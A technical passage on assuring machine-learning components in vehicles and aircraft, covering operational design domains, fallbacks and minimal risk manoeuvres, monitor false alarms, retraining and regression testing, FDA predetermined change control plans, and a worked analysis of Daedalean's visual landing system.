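Fitting a *decision tree*, a set of if-then rules, to simulated drives refined the limits of the ODD. Under one combination of light, fog and sun, the car is inside its ODD up to about 44 km/h and outside it above that. This limit is useful because the car can get back inside its ODD by slowing down, whereas it can't change the rain. However, another rule for the same combination puts the car inside its ODD above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy. The two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h on a dry day, so an engineer would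 have to resolve the conflict before letting a car act on them.

### Continuing, stopping or handing over

A restricted domain lets the vehicle continue with less capability. The alternatives are to end the journey or to give the task to a person, and each has different design requirements.

Road engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state in which an interrupted journey ends. Brettin and colleagues quote the SAE J3016 standard, which defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that the vehicle or its user brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the action that brings the vehicle to this condition, such as pulling over onto the hard shoulder.

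A minimal risk can still be unacceptable. A car that stops just past a blind bend may have done the best it could and still be in serious danger. Brettin and colleagues therefore reserve the term *safe state* for a state without unreasonable risk. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while a human driver follows behind. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a person would. They conclude that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

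Stopping works poorly as a degraded mode in aviation. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it has to continue with less capability or rely on the pilots. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but stopping on a runway is dangerous.

#### What each choice requires of the hardware

A vehicle that has to do more after a fault needs more of its equipment to survive the fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, November 2026) models this for a car with 18 main parts, eight of them sensors. For each type of fault, the designer decides whether the car must keep driving in a degraded mode or only has to stop safely. The table shows how much of the original design's performance must remain. Safety and fallback functions must remain complete in every case.

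| What the car must still do | Control | Planning | Localization | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop safely | 80% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Keep driving in a degraded mode | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Drive normally | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The initial design required the car to keep driving after any sensor fault. It had enough capability overall but failed in six cases because too little remained in a particular direction. The worst case was estimating the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. All 32 ways of choosing between driving on and stopping for five kinds of sensor fault were then tested. The design passed in four of them, all of which stop the car after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

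Removing each sensor in turn caused 292 additional failures under the original rules, but only 73 if the car stopped after every kind of sensor fault. The car that always stops faces an easier test, and the model leaves out the consequences of stopping more often, such as towing and stranded passengers, so the lower count does not mean that this car is four times as safe. Because all the inputs are invented, the study cannot show how many sensors a real car needs. It does show that designers should decide how the car will respond to each fault before they choose the hardware, because the same car can pass under one set of responses and fail under another.

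#### Handing over to a person

A driver can take over only if there is enough time. Suppose a driver who is reading needs ten seconds to put the book away and understand the situation on the road. At 108 km/h, the car travels 300 metres in that time, much farther than the 120 metres its sensors cover. A handover therefore suits limits that the car can predict, such as the end of the mapped motorway. After a sudden fault, the automation has to keep the car safe until the driver is ready, and it also needs a plan in case the driver never responds. The Uber car in Tempe had no such plan because its design relied on the operator to brake.

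A remote operator can be awake and waiting, but can control the car only while the connection holds. Brettin and colleagues examine a common proposal in which an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and a remote operator takes it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car, so the automated system would have to do it in conditions it was not designed for.

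Their solution is to allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, using an on-board system built for that purpose. In their example, the automated system drives on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather. A remote operator takes over when it rains, because the car can still bring itself to a safe stop. Nobody may drive the car in snow, because it cannot stop itself safely in those conditions.

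Requiring the car to be able to stop itself when the connection fails contradicts the popular promise that remote operators can handle whatever the automation can't. The requirement is also demanding, since Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to stop the car without human help amounts to highly automated driving. But the developer no longer has to prove that the mobile network is reliable, which would be very hard when someone else owns the masts. If the connection gets worse but doesn't fail, the operator can slow down and carry on. The study is conceptual and contains no measurements, but it seems right that before relying on any fallback, a developer should ask what happens if it fails partway through.

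### Switching to a simpler function

Many designs pair the learned function with a simpler, conventional one that does the same job less well. A monitor checks the learned function, and a switch hands control to the simpler one when the monitor raises an alarm. EASA's means of risk mitigation include monitoring the component's output in this way and recovering through "a traditional backup system". EASA also suggests letting users switch off an AI function if its errors distract them.

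Established methods are enough for the monitor, the switch and the backup, as they are for Bloomfield and Rushby's guards. EASA expects applicants to include these parts in the safety assessment and, where necessary, to show that they are sufficiently independent of the AI component.

Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, from the chipmaker Infineon and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describe how this might work in an electric car in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (2025). Motor-control software needs to know the rotor's angle, which a sensor normally measures. They replaced the sensor at higher speeds with a neural network that estimates the angle from the motor's currents and voltages.

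They first worked out how large an error the system can tolerate. In simulations, they added errors to the angle and checked whether the motor's speed stayed within 2 per cent of its target, allowing a deviation to last at most 10 milliseconds. Some errors larger than 5° were harmless, but they chose a cautious tolerance of ±3°. A monitor can then be designed to detect errors beyond that tolerance, which is a more definite task than detecting unusual inputs. There is little time to respond, since 10 milliseconds is one turn of the rotor at the test motor's speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute.

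The design has three levels of monitoring. At the component level, software checks the network's inputs and confidence. At the system level, monitors compare the network's output with expected behaviour and can switch to a backup controller or fixed rules. At the vehicle level, a mode manager keeps operation within the ODD and coordinates the change to a safe mode.

Scholz and colleagues tested four out-of-distribution detectors for the lowest level. The table gives the approximate share of samples each detector flagged at the strongest disturbance.

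| Disturbance | Mahalanobis distance | Simplified distance | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Signals shifted in time | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Signals too strong or too weak | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |

The offset is the most worrying case because it can push the angle outside the tolerance, and even the best detector misses about a third of the samples. In the last row, a low figure is better because the network handles signals of the wrong strength, so three of the four detectors would mostly raise needless alarms. Scholz and colleagues conclude that no single detector is enough and recommend adding checks at the system level. Some of these can be very simple. For example, the three currents in a typical three-phase motor add up to zero, so an offset in one current sensor shows up in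 the sum.

They do not test switching to a backup controller, so their figures show how often an alarm would occur but not whether the motor would keep running properly after the switch.

### How switching goes wrong

An alarm comes too late if the monitor's delay, the switch to the backup and the backup's manoeuvre together take longer than the time left before harm occurs. In Pai's runway example, only about 1.2 seconds are left after allowing for the pilot's reaction and the braking. A monitor that waits for many images to make its alarm more reliable could use up all of that time. The developer should set the time limit first and then measure what share of errors the monitor catches within it, because a monitor that eventually catches 95 per cent of errors may catch far fewer in time.

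**The alarms are false.** Every switch carries some risk, even a needless one. Suppose the learned function fails dangerously once in 100 hours, the monitor catches 90 per cent of those failures in time, and one switch in 1,000 ends in a dangerous event, perhaps because a car behind is too close. The dangerous events per hour are then:

- from failures the monitor misses: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- from failures it catches: 0.009 × 0.001 = 0.000009
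- from one false alarm an hour: 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

The total is about 0.002, a fifth of the 0.01 without a monitor, and half of it comes from false alarms. With ten false alarms an hour, the total rises to about 0.011, and the system would be safer without the monitor.

**The system switches back and forth.** If the limit is a single value and conditions hover around it, the mode can change every few seconds. Brettin and colleagues give the examples of limits at 90 per cent humidity or a connection delay of 250 milliseconds. The usual solution is to set a stricter condition for returning to normal mode than for staying in it. A car might enter the degraded mode when its detection range drops below 60 metres and return to normal mode only after the range has stayed above 80 metres for 30 seconds. After a hardware fault, it should stay in the degraded mode until a technician has found the cause,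 because a loose connector, for example, can start working again temporarily. The drawback is that the system spends more time with reduced capability than conditions require.

Switching to a degraded mode can fail because the operator isn't ready to take over. A pilot who has watched the system work for hundreds of hours may need several seconds just to notice the change of mode. Skills also fade without practice. If the backup is manual taxiing with a paper chart and the crew last did that two years ago, the degraded mode relies on a skill they may have lost. Developers can measure readiness by triggering the switch without warning in a simulator and timing how long crews take to control the situation, not just to press a button.

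**The fallback has the same weakness.** A conventional lane-following program is no help in fog if it uses the same camera as the network. A backup motor controller that calculates the angle from the same current sensors would be affected by their offset. This problem is easy to miss in testing because the backup may perform very well on average. But the system uses the backup only when the learned function can't be relied on, so developers should test it on the inputs that trigger the switch. If fog triggers the switch, for example, they should measure how often the backup fails in fog.

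Brettin and colleagues propose a separate system for the minimal risk manoeuvre, which makes independence easier to achieve. ISO 23793-1 instead makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system. This requires less equipment, but a fault in the driving system could then disable the manoeuvre as well.

### Withdrawing conditions from a whole fleet

All these mechanisms depend on the vehicle detecting its problem. When it doesn't, someone outside the vehicle has to restrict the operational domain. Suppose several of a company's robotaxis enter a stretch of motorway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the company takes all its cars off motorways until it has found and fixed the cause.

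This would restrict the operational domain of an entire fleet, which could still work on city streets. A ban on all motorways would be much broader than the problem, which concerns closed roads. Such a broad restriction is hard to avoid when vehicles fail to recognise the dangerous condition, because they would have to recognise closed motorways to obey a narrower ban. They can obey a ban on all motorways using only a map.

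The company would also need an exit condition for deciding when the cars could return to motorways. A period without incidents would be weak evidence, because cars that stay off motorways cannot encounter closures there. Tests with many different layouts of cones, barriers and police cars would be better evidence, provided they included layouts the developers had not seen while fixing the problem.

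## Retraining the component and approving the new version

Lifting a restriction like this usually requires changing the component, which for a neural network often means retraining it. Developers retrain a model either to prepare it for a degraded condition they expect, such as fog or the loss of a camera, or to repair a weakness that appeared in service.

Neither kind of retraining removes the need for a fallback. A model prepared in advance helps only in conditions its developers foresaw, and only if the system recognises them in time. Repairing a model by retraining takes weeks or months, while a taxiing crew may have seconds to react. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) lists a deterministic fallback among the things an AI system needs besides good technical performance.

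### Training for a fault in advance

Developers can train a network to keep working when a sensor is lost by blanking out some of its inputs at random during training. Suppose a system has three cameras, like the runway alignment system described earlier, and the training program blanks each one independently in 10 per cent of the examples. All three cameras then work in 72.9 per cent of the examples, and exactly one is missing in 24.3 per cent. Two are missing in only 2.7 per cent, so 100,000 examples contain about 900 for each missing pair. That may be too few if the aircraft has to stay on the runway with one camera, but blanking more often leaves fewer examples of normal operation.

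The alternative is to train a separate network for each degraded condition. Each network can specialise, but the developer has more models to assure, and if the system switches to the wrong network, that network receives inputs it was not trained for. With either design, the developer has to measure the error rate in each degraded condition separately and use it to set the limits of the degraded mode.

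Fog is harder to prepare for than a missing camera. A blank image is the same in training and in service, whereas simulated fog may differ from real fog in ways that affect a network's output. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images in which random pixels were turned black or white. The network did no better than chance on images with another kind of random noise, although the two kinds look much alike to people. When the noise in training and testing was the same, networks did better than people. Good results on simulated fog are therefore weak evidence of how well a network will perform in real fog.

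### Noticing a weakness in service

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that when operating data drift away from the training data, the model works in a domain where nobody has properly evaluated it. Many methods can detect this drift, but drift in the inputs doesn't show whether the component makes more errors. Errors are hard to count in service because nobody labels the images.

The developer of the taxiway sign reader can avoid this problem by comparing its readings with the airport map. Suppose 20 aircraft each fly eight hours a day and pass two signs an hour, or 320 signs a day in total, and the readings normally disagree with the map on one sign in 200. The developer wants to know if this rate doubles.

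| Signs per check | Expected disagreements | Alarm at | False alarms per year | Chance of noticing a doubled rate in one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about 3 days) | 5 | 10 | about 4 | 54% |
| 4,000 (about 12 days) | 20 | 30 | fewer than 1 | about 95% |

The short check reacts faster to a large change, and the long one is better at finding a small change, so it makes sense to run both. Developers have to make this kind of choice when they set thresholds and evaluation periods under EASA's objective SA-03. They should also count disagreements separately for each aircraft and airport, because if one camera in 20 fails and its disagreement rate rises tenfold, the fleet's average rises by less than 50%.

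Some weaknesses found in service have causes other than drift. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that US regulators authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls may be due more to gaps in the original testing than to slow changes in hospitals, although the figures don't separate the two.

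### Finding the cause

Hodge and colleagues want developers to write an *update strategy* before deployment. It defines the immediate response to a monitor's alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the problem. For the sign reader, the pattern of errors often shows what to repair.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on one aircraft only | Sensor, such as a dirty lens or worn mounting | Clean or replace it |
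| Disagreements at one airport, where people looking at the images side with the network | The map | Update the map |
| Errors on all aircraft, in a condition with few training images | Data | Collect more images and retrain |
| Two similar signs confused, in the training labels as well | Labels | Correct the labels, retrain, and rescore the old tests |
| Errors in a condition with many correctly labelled training images | Model | Change its size or training settings |
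| Errors in a condition that the ODD excludes or doesn't mention | ODD, or its enforcement | Enforce, narrow or extend the ODD |

Retraining is the right fix in only some of these cases, and it can do harm in the others. For example, a worn mounting makes the camera vibrate, which blurs the images. If the developer adds these images to the training set, the network may learn to interpret them, and its output would then no longer give any warning that the mounting is coming loose.

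Retraining also cannot help the network tell a B from an 8 when glare makes their images identical. Suppose 70 per cent of the signs behind such images show a B. The network then achieves the lowest possible error rate, 30 per cent, by always outputting B. If the old network output B and 8 equally often, retraining might raise its accuracy on these images from 50 to 70 per cent. But the new network might also report B with more confidence than before, and it would usually be wrong at an airport where most of these signs show an 8. The remedies are a filter or second camera that avoids the glare, or an ODD that excludes it.

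Asking people to read the same images is a rough way to check whether the images contain enough information to identify the sign. Better training may help if people can read a sign that the network misreads. If they can't, the image may lack the necessary information, although networks sometimes detect patterns that people overlook.

Failures that arise outside the model, such as those from an overloaded processor or from Uber's rule against emergency braking, need a different repair.

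### Collecting the data

Suppose the investigation shows that the sign reader makes too many errors when the sun is low, and the engineers want data from 1,000 new encounters with signs in low sun. If the sun is low for 2 per cent of signs, the fleet of 20 aircraft meets about six such signs a day, so collecting the data takes more than five months. The engineers can shorten this with dedicated runs at sunrise and sunset, but runs at one airport will not represent the others. The aircraft have to operate under a restriction while the data is being collected.

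They also need permission to use the recordings. EASA wants systems to record operational data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation, and retraining would be an additional use. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that data generated by pilots should be used only with the pilots' collective consent and strictly within the scope of the originally certified system. A retrained sign reader for the same aircraft might fall within that scope, but a new product trained on the same recordings probably would not.

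The engineers then have to keep training and test data apart. The encounters that revealed the weakness are the obvious ones to train on, so the engineers need different encounters for the test. If they train on low-sun images from some airports, they should test on images from other airports. They also need new test images if they update the network often.

### Forgetting

The quickest way to repair a network is to continue training the existing version on the new images. The loss function then measures only the errors on those images, so training can change weights that the network uses in other conditions. The network may then lose earlier abilities, which is called *forgetting*. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old images with the new ones, penalising large changes to the weights, or training again from the start on all the data. Even training from the start may not prevent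 it, because the new images change the balance of the training set.

In the following example, a developer has retrained the sign reader to work better in rain. The last column shows the share of the sign reader's errors that the crew also misses. All figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Share of signs | Errors, old version | Errors, new version | Errors the crew misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
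| Clear day | 70% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Rain | 20% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Night | 8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Low sun | 2% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 50% |

The new version makes 12,900 errors per million signs, over a quarter fewer than the old version's 17,800. Average accuracy, the usual measure, rises from 98.2 to 98.7 per cent. But errors triple in low sun, which also dazzles the crew. As a result, the number of errors that nobody notices rises from 790 to 933, which makes the operation 18 per cent more dangerous.

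### Testing for regressions

Software engineers call the loss of something that used to work a *regression*, and they rerun old tests after every change to find them. To find regressions in a network, the test set has to contain enough examples of each condition. A random sample of 1,000 signs would include about 20 in low sun. A new version that misreads 6 per cent of signs in low sun would still have a 29 per cent chance of reading all 20 correctly. Testing on 1,000 signs in low sun would make the regression hard to miss, because the developer would expect about 20 errors from the old version and 60 from the new one.

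It also helps to run both versions on the same images and count the changes in each direction. If the new version makes 40 more errors in low sun, it may have corrected 5 old errors and introduced 45 new ones, or corrected 15 and introduced 55. The new errors, called *negative flips*, are worth inspecting individually because they may share a cause, such as one type of sign, that can't be seen from the total.

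Two training runs on the same data usually give slightly different networks, so small changes in score are unavoidable. A developer who compares 50 conditions, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three apparent regressions even if nothing has got worse. The developer should decide before the test how much deterioration is acceptable in each condition, allowing the least where an error is most dangerous. Deciding afterwards makes it tempting to dismiss a real regression as chance.

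A new version can also give the same answers with a smaller margin. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe *certificates* that measure this margin. An image x has a certificate c if no disturbance δ smaller than c changes the network's output f:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < c

If retraining reduces the certificate for an image of a sign from 0.8 to 0.2 and the camera's noise has a size of 0.5, only the old version is guaranteed to give the same reading despite the noise, even if both versions read the sign correctly in the test. The guarantee covers small disturbances, not fog or a new type of sign. A wrong answer can also have a large certificate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose running robustness tests continuously, not just once before approval.

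### Updating the safety assessment and releasing the new version

After the network is retrained, any monitor that uses its internal features needs new averages and thresholds and has to be tested again. The estimated probability of each failure mode and the limits of the degraded modes may also change. Hodge and colleagues require independent testers for models in safety-critical systems, and a safety case that the developer maintains throughout the system's life. If the new version fails verification, the team collects more data or changes the component's requirements.

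The safest first stage of a release is a *shadow run*, in which the new version processes live images while the crew sees only the old version's readings. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 allows for such "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. Ten days with the fleet of 20 aircraft would provide 3,200 encounters, enough to find a large general fault. But only about 64 would be in low sun, where the new version in the example would make about four errors and the old one about one. The targeted tests are therefore still needed alongside a shadow run.

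Shadow runs suit a component that only displays information, because the camera records the same images whichever version is running. For the same reason, the developer can replay old recordings through the new version. If the network steers the aircraft, the new version would have flown a slightly different path and the camera would have recorded different images, so neither method shows how the new version would perform in control.

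After the shadow run, the developer can install the new version on a few aircraft, then on the rest. The developer needs to be able to roll back to the old version at every stage, so it has to keep the old weights together with the matching monitor thresholds and image-processing software. Rolling back also restores the old weakness, so the restriction that protected against it has to return at the same time. Rollback may be impossible if the update came with a new camera that the old version cannot use.

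### Frozen models and learning in service

EASA's Issue 02 and its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, both require the model to stay frozen in operation, but a developer can still train a new version offline and have it approved. EASA told Halldale that it expects such updates to go through "controlled and documented change processes". EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists reinforcement learning among the additions but does not mention online learning. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn by trial and reward in a simulator and then be frozen before anyone flies with it, whereas online learning continues in operation.

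The advantage of learning in service is speed, since a sign reader that learned from every flight might adapt to new signs within days. But a regression like the one in the example could then reach the cockpit before anyone had tested for it. If each aircraft learned separately, a fleet of 20 would soon have 20 different sign readers, and investigators would have to reconstruct which weights were in use at the time of an accident. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* finds the same difference in medicine, where current rules require major revalidation with every major update. This requirement is a minor problem for models that developers update occasionally, but a major one for models that learn in or near real time.

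Even occasional updates can leave too little time to gather evidence about each version. As calculated earlier, 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each per year need a year without failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A developer who retrains every year would replace the component just as that test ended. Replayed recordings can recover some of the lost evidence for a display, but much less for a component that steers.

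The approval procedure also depends on who makes the change. If a control tower used the sign reader, the air navigation provider would handle a new version through its own change management process, and the authority would approve the complete change. EASA notes that only providers of air traffic services must carry out a full safety assessment for such a change. Other providers, such as those that supply navigation signals, must show that their service will still behave as specified.

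### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek approval for future updates in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes and their tests in a *predetermined change control plan*, which FDA reviews with the initial application for the device. If FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not legally binding, and FDA stresses that the plans are optional.

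According to the December 2024 edition of the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and its effect on the device. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.
- The *impact assessment* weighs their benefits and risks.

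StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, summarises the protocol's four parts. The table applies them to the sign reader, although FDA's guidance does not cover aircraft.

| Part of the protocol | What it covers | Possible entry for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How the developer collects and labels data and keeps test data sealed | Images from at least ten airports, none of which appears in both training and test data |
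| Retraining | What triggers it and what may change | An airport introduces a new sign design; only the weights may change |
| Performance evaluation | Test methods and limits for acceptance | At most 2 per cent errors in low sun, shown on 1,000 encounters |
| Update procedures | Release, information for users, and later monitoring | A ten-day shadow run, then a notice to crews |

The approach would catch the regression in low sun only because the example names that condition. A plan that required just higher average accuracy would let the dangerous version pass with the regulator's advance approval.

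The acceptance limits should also compare each version with the one the regulator originally reviewed. If each update may instead be half a percentage point worse than the previous one in some condition, performance in that condition can fall by five points over ten updates without any update breaking the limits. Under a related FDA rule, manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

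A manufacturer that makes a change listed in its plan but departs from the protocol will in most cases need a new application, and changing the plan itself generally requires one too. The procedure therefore suits foreseeable updates, such as adding images from a new scanner. It is much less useful for repairing an unexpected failure, because the manufacturer did not know the cause, and therefore the change needed, when it wrote the plan.

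FDA also wants the labelling to tell users that a device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. This matters for safety because users learn the conditions in which a system tends to fail. If an update changes those conditions, a pilot who knows that the old sign reader was unreliable in rain but reliable in low sun will check the new version in the wrong conditions.

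Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had an authorised plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). A protocol was publicly reported for 83 per cent of these plans, a way to notify users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. The study covers public reporting, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential files that hospitals can't see.

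The FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, in February 2020, before the study period. Its manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and write that the barriers to wider use are still unidentified. Manufacturers' difficulty in specifying changes years ahead may be one. The study does not show whether devices with a plan improve faster or fail less often, which another industry would want to know before copying the procedure.

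### Changing the ODD and automating the release

A repair is much simpler if the ODD stays the same. If the sign reader's ODD already includes low sun, the developer needs new data, a new model and new test results, but the stated conditions of use remain valid. To add snow, the developer also has to revise the ODD and its data requirements, look for new hazards and rewrite the limits that the monitors enforce. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that this kind of change is slow and costly, and they consider it a bigger problem than detecting drift.

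They also call for a safe version of *MLOps*, the software and procedures companies use to automate the training, testing and release of models. Following a 2023 proposal by Zeller and colleagues, they want an infrastructure that continuously assesses and validates an AI system in production without human intervention. In their design, checks against the ODD identify individual inputs that need protection and show when the ODD needs to change. Engineers use explanations of single predictions to understand what the model is doing.

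Much of this work can be automated. A program can rerun 50 regression tests every night, compare the negative flips and block any version that exceeds a limit, and it is less likely to skip a step than a tired engineer. Deciding whether a cluster of errors comes from the labels, the camera or the ODD is harder to automate, because the evidence may be in a maintenance log or a conversation with a pilot. Automated tests also cover only the conditions someone has listed. In the example, a pipeline without a separate test for low sun would have approved the more dangerous version.

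## A worked analysis of a visual landing system

An annex to Issue 02 applies EASA's guidance to several example systems. The first is the Visual Landing System (VLS), a camera-based landing aid from the Zurich company Daedalean. EASA and Daedalean had already written a joint report on neural networks in aviation in 2020. Most of the numbers come from Daedalean's later project with the FAA, which Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, also known as the *VLS Project Report*.

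EASA did not intend its example to be complete, and some of the questions have no published answer. Illustrative answers fill those gaps below.

### From camera image to cockpit display

The VLS helps the pilot of a small private aircraft land by day in good weather. A forward-facing camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network, the *runway detector*, looks for runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next. The pilot selects a runway on the display. The software then crops the image around that runway, shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to a second network, the *runway extractor*.

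The extractor does not output the aircraft's position. It outputs six numbers that describe how the runway lies in the image:

- the two coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued to the horizon
- three angles
- the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway

It also estimates how uncertain these numbers are, using an ensemble of four networks with the same design but different random initial weights.

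A conventional program converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude with a fixed formula. The formula uses the runway's real width, which the program looks up in a database, because a wide runway far away can look the same as a narrow one nearby. A filter then smooths the results by combining them with a simple model of how an aircraft descends.

The display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and above or below the planned descent path, much as a conventional instrument landing system does. The pilot flies by hand and keeps looking outside. The display also outlines the runway where the network has located it. If the outline fits the runway in the picture, the calculated position should be right, provided the runway width in the database is correct. EASA considers the outline a powerful explanation for the user, and it is easier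 to check than a confidence value.

### The completed checklist

Entries in italics are illustrative additions. All others come from the published case, though the wording is condensed.

| Question | Answer | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it, and for what? | A private pilot, as advice during the approach. *The pilot needs an hour of training on the display.* | Breakdown into four functions: detect the runway, guide, monitor, connect to the aircraft | How Daedalean collected pilots' views |
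| Which AI level? | 1A | The system only displays information | The level would rise with a link to an autopilot |
| What is the OD? | Daytime visual flight; marked, hard-surface runway in the database; 0.3–2 nautical miles (NM) from the runway; 100–2,300 ft above ground; approach angle 2.5–8°; up to 5° to the side; heading within 30° of the runway's; pitch up to 20°; roll up to 30°; sun more than 5° above the horizon; visibility at least 4 km | Written operating limits | *How the limits depend on each other* |
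| What is the extractor's ODD? | The OD's limits on position, plus image brightness 30–140, contrast 25–95, sharpness above 4.5, and the whole runway in view | Over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports | Too little data from bad weather, deserts and runways wider than 50 m |
| How does the system detect inputs outside these limits? | It checks position, image quality and the ensemble's uncertainty, and disables its output if the input is out of range | Test of the uncertainty score on stored images | *Performance in haze, glare or with a dirty lens* |
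| Failure: no guidance | Minor. The pilot notices the missing display | Happened in flight | An automatic warning |
| Failure: false runway | Minor. The pilot compares the picture with the view outside | Happened in flight | *How often pilots would miss it* |
| Failure: wrong guidance without a warning | Major or hazardous, depending on the source. The pilot notices by looking outside. *The system also compares its distance with GPS* | Happened in flight | Which severity applies |
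| Failure: monitoring stops working | Major. The pilot cross-checks other instruments | Analysis only | *An independent check that the monitor is running* |
| What performance does it need? | *At most 10⁻⁵ cases per flight hour of guidance that is more than 0.5° wrong for over 2 seconds without a warning* | None | The published case names the quantities to limit but gives no target values |
| What happens in the degraded mode? | Guidance goes off, and the pilot makes a visual approach. *If the runway is not in sight, the pilot breaks off the landing* | Failure analysis | *How quickly pilots react, measured in a simulator* |
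| What does it record? | Images, outputs and data from other sensors | Done in the flight tests | *Thresholds and review periods* |
| When does the developer retrain? | *When guidance is more than 0.5° wrong in over 1 in 1,000 approaches inside the ODD, and the cause lies in the data or the model* | None | *Whether there are enough recordings to measure this* |

### Failures in the air

In March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated the VLS in Florida, making 18 approaches over two flights with FAA staff on board. On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. Several later approaches went wrong, and these are more useful for the analysis.

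When the pilot turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer was so slow that it ran the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. On two approaches to an airport that was not in the training data, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to track the correct one. It detected the problem from its own high uncertainty and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway.

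On the second flight, the system twice tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The out-of-distribution check was switched off that day because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version easily detects the first of these situations and gives no guidance.

None of the three checks would have caught the error in the database. One runway's stored width was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and height, although the angle of descent stayed within 0.3°. The image was normal, and the outline on the display would still have fitted the runway. If the stored width is 10 per cent too small, every distance and height estimate is also 10 per cent too small, which at 2 NM is a distance error of about 370 metres. The checklist therefore adds a comparison with GPS, which would easily reveal such an error because its assumed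 uncertainty is 10 metres.

Losing GPS may also disable the position check when the pilot most needs the VLS. The published check also uses a rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation, yet one aim of the FAA project was to find out whether the VLS could serve as a backup when GPS fails or is jammed. The developer would have to define this as a separate degraded mode. For example, the display could continue only for a runway the pilot had selected before GPS was lost, with the message "Position check unavailable".

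### Major or hazardous?

The FAA project rates unnoticed wrong guidance as major and assigns the guidance function to level C, because the pilot should see the error. EASA assumes that its version of the system can contribute to failures "up to Hazardous", one grade higher, but gives no detailed reason.

The difference could determine whether EASA would accept the system. A hazardous failure usually requires level B, at least on large aircraft, and EASA does not yet accept level B for AI components under Issue 02.

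The lower grade is harder to justify in haze because haze, like the fog in Pai's example, affects the camera and the pilot at the same time. In haze, the grade depends on the monitor switching the guidance off in time.

### The missing performance figure

The checklist's target is the approximate level C rate used earlier. At one approach per flight hour, demonstrating it directly would take about 300,000 approaches without a failure. Even 18 approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent.

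A tester also needs to know the aircraft's true position. The system measures the aircraft's vertical angle from a point 1 kilometre beyond the start of the runway. From there, 10 metres of GPS uncertainty corresponds to about 0.12° when the aircraft is 2 NM out, but 0.37° at 0.3 NM. Ordinary GPS is therefore too coarse to test a limit of 0.5° near the end of the approach.

The network's own errors appear to be a more immediate limit. The table shows example errors that Balduzzi and colleagues report after 275 rounds of training. These are errors in the height of the vanishing point in the image, which affects the calculated position.

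| Validation images | Median error | Largest error in the best 95% of images | Errors within the predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training runways | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 73% |
| Runways left out of training | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels | 23% |

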